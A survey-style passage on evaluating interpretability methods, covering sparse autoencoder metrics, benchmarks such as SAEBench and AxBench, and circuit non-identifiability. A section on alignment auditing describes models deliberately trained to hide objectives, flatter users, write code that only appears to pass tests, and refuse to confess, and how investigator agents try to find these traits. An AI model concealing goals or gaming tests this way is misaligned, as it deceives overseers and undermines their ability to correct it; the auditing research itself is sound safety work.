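- Loss recovered is (*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H*_orig − *H*₀), where *H* is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. *H*_orig is its normal loss, *H*\* is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and *H*₀ is the loss with zeros there.

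Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.5, rises to 2.8 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and rises to 10 when zeros replace them. The loss recovered is (2.8 − 10) / (2.5 − 10) = 0.96. If using the mean activation instead of zeros gave a loss of 5.5, the same SAE would score (2.8 − 5.5) / (2.5 − 5.5) = 0.90. The score depends on the choice of ablation because the ablated loss is defined as a score of 0, as it is in circuit scores.

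An SAE can do well on all three and still have useless features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active feature, and nobody would learn anything from it.

Sparsity can also make features worse through feature absorption. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE with a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature has to activate both on text about pigs. If the "mammal" feature becomes "mammal, except pigs", only the "pig" feature has to activate. This lowers L0 without harming the reconstruction, but the new feature is misleading because a person who looked at its strongest examples would probably still label it "mammal".

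### Automated interpretability scoring

An SAE has too many features for people to check by hand, so researchers use language models to describe the features and test the descriptions. SAEBench does this in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads passages that activate a feature, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description.
2. A judge model receives the description and 14 unlabelled passages. Two activate the feature most strongly, two more come from a sample weighted by activation, and ten are random.
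3. The judge predicts which passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

A judge can score high on this test without recognising most of the activating passages. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right on 10 of the 14 passages, or 71%. A judge that recognises half of the activating passages and makes no other mistakes scores 86%. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 50 activating passages and 50 others, so the same two judges would score 50% and 75%. The results of the two tests therefore aren't comparable, even though both are called an "automated interpretability score".

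*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of automated interpretability scoring. In detection scoring, described above, the judge picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the tokens marked in each passage are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, which takes the most compute, a model predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

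The choice of test passages also matters because a description may fit a feature's strongest activations but not the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) checked for this by scoring descriptions on randomly chosen text alone, and concluded that its high scores did not come only from the strongest examples.

### The eight measures in SAEBench

SAEBench adds six measures to loss recovered and automated interpretability:

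| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text using the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a judge can predict a feature's activation from a description |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to detect a concept, such as the language of a text |
| Feature absorption | How often specific features take over from a general one |
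| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one fact about a city or person and leaves the others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features corrects a classifier that relies on the wrong concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class harms only that class's classifier |

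For SCR, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on a biased sample, for example one in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. They then remove the features most closely associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced sample:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before).

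If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession would reach 90%, SCR is 0.5.

The main finding was that SAEs with better scores on the usual proxies don't reliably score better on the other measures. For example, gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs but consistently did worse on absorption. Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design, but made most designs worse at keeping concepts separate.

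Karvonen and colleagues present this as a gap between proxies and practical performance, but most of their other measures are also proxies. They describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic. Unlearning is the closest to a practical task, but Gemma-2-2B had enough relevant knowledge for only one of the existing test sets to be usable. Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

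### Matryoshka SAEs

The clearest example of a design that looks worse on the usual proxies is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It must rebuild the activation several times, using only the first *m* features each time, for a series of increasing sizes *m*. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues tested, BatchTopK controls the sparsity, so the loss is

*L* = Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖² + α*L*_aux,

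where *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features and *L*_aux discourages features that never activate.

Suppose "mammal" is among the first 1,000 features and "pig" comes later. The first 1,000 features have to reconstruct activations from texts about pigs without "pig", so "mammal" has to be active on those texts. This discourages absorption. However, overall reconstruction is worse, because the early features have to work both alone and as part of the full dictionary.

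Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with 40 to 200 active features did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs recovered more of the loss at the same sparsity, so a comparison based only on loss recovered would have led researchers to reject the Matryoshka design.

Matryoshka SAEs often did no better than other designs when more than 200 features were active, and their lead on SCR didn't appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that the ranking of designs depends on the model.

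### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations made from features they chose. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each activation is a sum of a few feature directions with varying strengths. The directions overlap, some features tend to occur together, and many form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

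They also recommend training an SAE with 4,096 features on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 processor. For their own results, they trained five SAEs with different seeds at each sparsity level. They score an SAE by how closely its directions match the true ones, and by the F1 of its features, which is high if a feature is active on the same samples as the corresponding true feature.

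Matryoshka SAEs came first on both scores despite poor explained variance, which agrees with the results on Gemma-2-2B. But their best F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained on the correct labels. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each from the activation before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs rose but their match with the true features got worse.

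Korznikov and colleagues used simpler data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all common ones. Matryoshka did not do meaningfully better than BatchTopK here. The two tests differ in their number of dimensions, relative dictionary size and relationships between features, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Both show that high explained variance is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

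### An audit of SAEBench

Since SAEBench was published, its maintainers have added a version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses each classifier's penalty strength by cross-validation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested this measure and five of the original measures.

He began by scoring one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different evaluation seeds. The SAE never changed, so any variation was noise in the measure. If the five scores have a standard deviation of *s*, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.93*s* before the gap is statistically reliable:

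| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, success at changing the chosen fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP with 50 features, one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another for the difference to stand out from the noise. SAEBench aims to make every measure deterministic. Fixing the evaluation seed achieves that, but it hides the noise without reducing it.

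Chanin then trained four kinds of Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three training seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the four kinds, and four of those seven were basic reconstruction metrics. On nine others, including SCR with ten features and one-feature sparse probing, a different kind scored best with each seed. If the winner were picked at random for each seed, this would happen 37.5% of the time. When researchers train each variant only once, their published ranking may reflect differences between seeds rather than between variants.

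SCR and TPP had worse problems than noise. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. On SynthSAEBench, TPP with ten features had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the SAEs matched the true features. SCR's correlation with ten features was 0.65, but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features, SCR's correlation was −0.64. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

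This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which they did best. RAVEL, sparse probing and the synthetic data still support the case. Chanin did not audit absorption, which is meant to diagnose one specific fault. He co-authored both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so an audit by somebody else with different synthetic data would be useful.

### Features that change with the training seed

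A design can have stable scores even if its features change between training runs. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

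The SAEs shared only 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 32,000 features, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. In a comparison of nine SAEs in Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Shared features tended to be easier to describe, but some unshared ones also had good descriptions, including one that activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

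The result also depends on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that more than 90% of features were shared. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and the basic ReLU design, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK.

The 30% figure may overstate how damaging the instability is. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones individually have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface forms. They also show, on synthetic data, that SAEs can recover the same low-dimensional space with different features, much as two people can describe every point on a floor using axes along the walls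 or along the diagonals. In such cases, the particular features an SAE finds are one valid choice of axes rather than a discovery about the data.

Two SAEs could tie on a leaderboard that ranks them by average scores even if most of their features differ. A researcher who published an explanation of a feature in one might then find nothing like it in the other. Organisers could add a stability score, but they would have to use it alongside other measures, because principal components hardly change between runs and are not sparse. Organisers would also have to require different starting seeds, or an entrant could get perfect stability by reusing one.

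### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual scores would reveal that a model had learned nothing. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose learned weights they had replaced with random ones. In a control, they gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so the activations had no consistent relation to the text.

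In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random versions' scores differed more in smaller models. Explained variance was often similar for the two versions.

The high scores may be accurate. A random transformer still turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "dog", and a judge can describe it correctly. That feature reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues found signs of this difference. Features of the random models tended to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens, while features of the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers.

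Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on Pythia-1B. SAEs from the trained model did much better than SAEs from a randomised model on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. They did worse on TPP, although Karvonen and colleagues consider TPP scores from different models hard to compare. A randomised model is therefore a useful baseline for only some measures. A leaderboard that lists an SAE's automated interpretability score should also list the score of the same design on a randomised model, because the gap may be small.

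### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. They froze the decoder at random directions, froze the encoder at random weights, or let the decoder move only slightly, keeping each direction's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

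| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

They conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs by citing scores from two different baselines. One scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the fully trained SAE, and the other scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72. No single baseline matches the fully trained SAE on every measure. The nearly frozen decoder, which does best on RAVEL, is 13 points behind on five-feature probing. Across all their models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

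The baselines are also less random than they sound. Probing uses only the encoder, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn what probing measures. The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline for that test, and it did worse. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a nearly frozen decoder can still learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues have better evidence for their view in a test that raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.3 to an unrelated feature, because the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68.

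Their conclusion about the metrics mostly holds despite these objections. A frozen decoder with random directions comes within 0.03 of a trained SAE on one-feature probing, so a high score there is weak evidence that the directions are right. The baselines are easy to add to any comparison, and if a new design can't clearly beat them, there is no good reason to think it has found better features.

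### Whether researchers agree on a protocol

They don't yet, as the settings in four of these studies show:

| Study | Where the SAEs were trained | Training text | Tokens | Dictionary size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12; Pythia-160M, layer 8 | The Pile | 500 million | About 4,000 to 65,000 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 19; Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | OpenWebText | 500 million | 73,728 or 131,072 |
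| Heap and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, many layers | RedPajama | 100 million | 64 times the activation's length |
| Paulo and Belrose, main experiment | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP layer | The Pile | 8 billion | 32,768 |

The studies had different aims, so they didn't all need the same settings. But even Karvonen et al. and Korznikov et al., who both compared designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, used different text, learning rates and batch sizes. Chanin used the same layer for his audit, training on 300 million tokens in one experiment and 1.5 billion in another.

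This layer has become an informal common test site, which is some progress. SAEBench provides a matched set of SAEs for comparison, and SynthSAEBench provides a complete recipe. Competing tests also exist, such as *CE-Bench* (2025), which uses contrast to evaluate interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe the whole field's standards as still evolving, and that description fits SAE research.

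The number of seeds would be the hardest part of a protocol to enforce. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, one-feature probing scores for a fully trained SAE had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three seeds. If two designs both vary that much, a researcher would need about 14 training runs of each for a gap of 0.02 to be twice its standard error. Each run took about 12 hours on an A100 GPU, so the comparison would need more than 300 GPU-hours for one layer and one sparsity level. Researchers without that much compute can still report the spread over three seeds and treat gaps of about 0.02 as ties.

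## Judging methods by practical tasks

Researchers can score how well people or programs do a task with a method's help, instead of scoring the method's explanations directly. They compare the result with the best achievable without looking inside the model, for example by prompting it or reading its outputs. Suppose a detector built from SAE features catches 90% of harmful requests, and another language model catches 92% just by reading them. The SAE then offers no advantage on this task, even if it reconstructs activations well.

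Such a test needs no ablation and no known mechanism, so it avoids the main problems with the scores above. But it doesn't measure faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system shows.

### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks. In concept detection, a method must recognise texts that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, it must make a model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. The tests used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope features.

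The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 short examples, half of which contained it. The simplest, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. If the resulting direction is *w*, then *h* · *w* measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation *h*, and adding α*w* to *h* steers the model towards the concept.

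Wu and colleagues scored detection by AUROC. For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

or 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent answer that mentions the bridge but only partly follows the instruction gets 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.5. An answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the instruction gets 0. The formula therefore penalises excessive steering, which makes models worse at following instructions. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on five instructions and scored the method on five others.

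These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
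| Linear probe, a classifier trained on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was the best steering method. Its average score rose from 0.71 in the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the SAE score stayed at about 0.165.

Bad labels explain most of the SAEs' poor detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Similarly, the linear probe was nearly the best method for detection and nearly the worst for steering. A direction can distinguish texts about a concept even if the model does not use that direction to write about the concept.

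The detection scores are also weak evidence that a method has learned anything about Gemma. A classifier that only counted the words in the text scored 0.914, almost the same as the better SAE method. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, while Gemma wrote the ordinary examples without it, so differences in style may have helped this classifier.

### A second attempt with better labels

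Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs. They labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely reached that share in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches and tested them with AxBench's scoring method in two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

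On several forums, the SAE features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. They did worse than prompting, although they nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also repeated the original test with 100 random features and their published labels, and the results largely agreed with AxBench's.

The new result doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA, because the LoRA scores come from the original concepts and layers. LoRA might also have scored higher with the new, simpler labels, as prompting did. The new test keeps only the 50 best matches, so it measures how well the most promising features work, while AxBench measures whether a user who wants a particular concept can find a feature for it. Both matter, but the new test is less useful to someone who needs to control a specific behaviour, since the SAE may not have a good feature for it.

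Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the language-model judge gave some answers 0 for topic even though they clearly included the right one. In a small trial, students rated some answers higher than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another. AxBench's absolute scores may therefore be too low, but prompting still ranks first.

### Adding SAEs to a set of classifiers

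In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on a task that seems to suit them better. They trained classifiers on a model's activations to answer yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. SAE features might help when good training data is scarce, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the data.

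They collected 113 datasets and ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE classifier used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five standard kinds, including logistic regression, trained directly on the model's activations.

With so many datasets and SAEs, an SAE will sometimes win by luck. The researchers therefore measured the effect of adding SAE classifiers to a set of existing ones. For each dataset, they chose the classifier with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE classifier scores 0.91 and 0.88. The SAE classifier would be chosen, and adding it would lower the final result by 0.01.

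With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the problem harder in four ways:

- They used as few as two training examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- They changed the test data, for example by putting it in another language.

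On average, SAEs did not meaningfully improve results in the first three cases, and they often did worse than logistic regression in the fourth. For the last two, the researchers compared a single SAE classifier with logistic regression, because they couldn't use corrupted or unrepresentative validation data to identify the best method.

SAE features seemed useful for finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simple baselines found these too. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

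Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that linear probes, which need little compute, were better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly because of this result, the team deprioritized fundamental SAE research for the time being. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Both studies also tested only current SAEs, and only on classification, where people know in advance what they are looking for.

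### Looking for a planted behaviour

In an audit, investigators look for a fault without knowing what it is. The model may also hide it, so prompting should be less reliable than it is on AxBench. This gives methods that look inside a model a better chance to prove useful.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such exercise, in which researchers trained a model to pursue reward in ways its developers wouldn't want and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show which tools led to success, and no team could repeat the search once it knew the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with language-model agents, which can start each search with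 no memory of earlier ones.

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that only appears to pass its tests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on a mix of 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that described it.

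Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess. One method (SFT) used only examples of acceptable answers, and the other (KTO) also penalised confessions. Before this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and in most set-ups it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times per model in each of 13 set-ups, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

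### Which tools helped the investigator

The most successful tools didn't look inside the model:

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
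| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In a second tool, it writes what a user might say, and in prefilling, it continues an answer that someone else began. These tools helped only when another model generated 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

For example, one behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model wrote users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work there. The agent then compared the model's answers to different users, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour.

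There were five such tools: SAE features, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-token predictions. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Planted with | Trained not to confess with | Change from chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
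| Conversations | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

These averages include steering towards honesty, which did badly everywhere. The overall figures imply that the other four tools would average about 3 points above chat alone, still far below the best tools that needed no internal access. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

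SAEs did help in one case. On a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features about governance and regulation. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that used generated prompts. The researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, to develop the tools, so it is not an independent test of any of them.

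The ranking of the leading tools has changed little since AuditBench's release. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for chat alone and more than 50% for the two best tools, which also lead in the figures above: text completion and writing users' messages with generated prompts.

### Planted behaviours and weak investigators

Training a model on a narrow behaviour can leave traces that would be absent if the behaviour had developed gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models unusually easy to audit. The way they planted the behaviours also affects how the tools rank. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, compared with an implied rate of about 31% on the others. It probably works so well on the document-trained models because they learned from documents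 about their own behaviour and tend to write similar text when they continue a document.

On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. This does not show in an average over all 56 models. Nobody knows which group best resembles a future model with a real fault, so the results for each group are more useful than the overall ranking.

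Success also depends on how well the agent uses a tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Steering towards honesty made some models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions instead of checking whether the code cheated. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve.

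The design of the tools makes the comparison harder to interpret. The agent could guide the generated prompts with a hint, but the SAE, activation-oracle and logit-lens tools always used the same 50 general prompts. If a behaviour appears only with certain users, its features may never activate on those prompts. AuditBench shows that these versions of the tools added little for this agent, but not that activations contain less useful evidence than outputs. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, investigators without access to model internals failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed, which suggests that outputs can be insufficient.

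The ten guesses also make the test lenient. An agent could succeed with one correct guess and nine wrong ones, and a developer who didn't know the answer would have to investigate all ten.

### The pragmatic position

Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which is organised around practical tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete mechanistic understanding. Nanda and colleagues argued for pragmatic interpretability in 2025, starting from the weakness of proxy scores such as reconstruction error. Kantamneni and colleagues think that a method that advances understanding should help with a real task that is hard to fake, and that researchers should test it against strong baselines.

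Practical tasks give researchers good reason not to accept proxy scores as evidence of progress. They can produce results that count against a researcher's own method, and one such result led Google DeepMind's team to change its priorities. Comparison with simple baselines also shows when a task is easy, because an SAE's success at detecting a concept is less impressive if word counts do almost as well.

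The case for practical tasks is weaker as an argument for replacing tests of faithfulness. Difference-in-means beat SAEs on both of AxBench's tasks, but it provides only one direction for a concept that somebody has already named. The best auditing tools don't reveal which components produce a behaviour. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to detect or remove a fault, but a researcher who wants to know how the model works learns little from either result. If funding and attention go to the methods with the highest scores, methods for changing behaviour may displace explanatory ones.

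Failure on a task doesn't refute an explanation either. In the coding example, the features were relevant, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion. A practical task would be better evidence about explanations if simpler methods had already failed at it and success required a specific prediction about the mechanism. AxBench and the classification tests don't meet that standard. Audits could come closer if researchers used faults that arose by accident, let every tool examine the same prompts, counted false accusations and repeated the test with several investigators.

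## When several circuits score equally well

Scores may not be enough to choose between explanations of how a model works. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies the term to explanations, calling them non-identifiable if two incompatible ones meet the same standard equally well.

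*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy it, and the model outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Ablating a component sets it to 0.

| What remains | Output on a normal run | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model (A and B) | X | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | X | 1 | X |
| Only B | X | X | 1 |
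| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On normal runs, A alone and B alone both match the model perfectly. Preferring small circuits makes things worse because it rejects the pair, the only complete description, and leaves A and B tied. Setting each component to 1 favours the pair over either component alone. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also reject A alone. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

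The paper generalises this by treating an explanation *e* as something that answers questions *q* about a model. Its error is

*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(model's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)],

where *D* measures the difference between two answers and the average runs over whichever questions the researcher has chosen. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted candidates has the lowest error. Circuit faithfulness asks only what the model outputs on the test prompts, while IIA asks about the effects of swaps. If some candidate answers everything correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect candidates.

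### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates by dividing each neuron's activations into one range for 0 and another for 1. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

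They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms' intermediate steps to groups of neurons with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

These totals overstate the disagreement. For a circuit in another XOR network, the paper lists 24 readings. In some of them, the first two neurons compute NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0), so they can output (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 0), but never (0, 1). In one such reading, a neuron in the next layer negates the first value, and in another it applies NOR to both. The two readings give the same result for every pair that occurs and differ only for (0, 1), which the network never produces by itself. The evidence also ruled out most algorithms for this network, since only four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR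 had a perfect match.

The number of explanations still grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Choosing the sparsest circuit also failed to narrow the explanations to one.

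Training a network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the counts, possibly because it left less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so we can't use the toy results to predict how many explanations a language model would have. The largest network in the paper distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, but its earlier layers were too large to search.

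### Different circuits for one task in language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a meaningless sequence, such as answering "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a control sample, which gave 15 circuits per model. They chose ACDC over EAP-IG, the best method on average in MIB, because EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC.

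The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger. A researcher who compared only their edges might conclude that the models process rare words differently. The paper tested that conclusion in three ways:

- It measured whether edges found in only one band also helped on the others. They did, broadly.
- It kept only the edges that most bands shared. In every model above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
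- It swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, and found them interchangeable.

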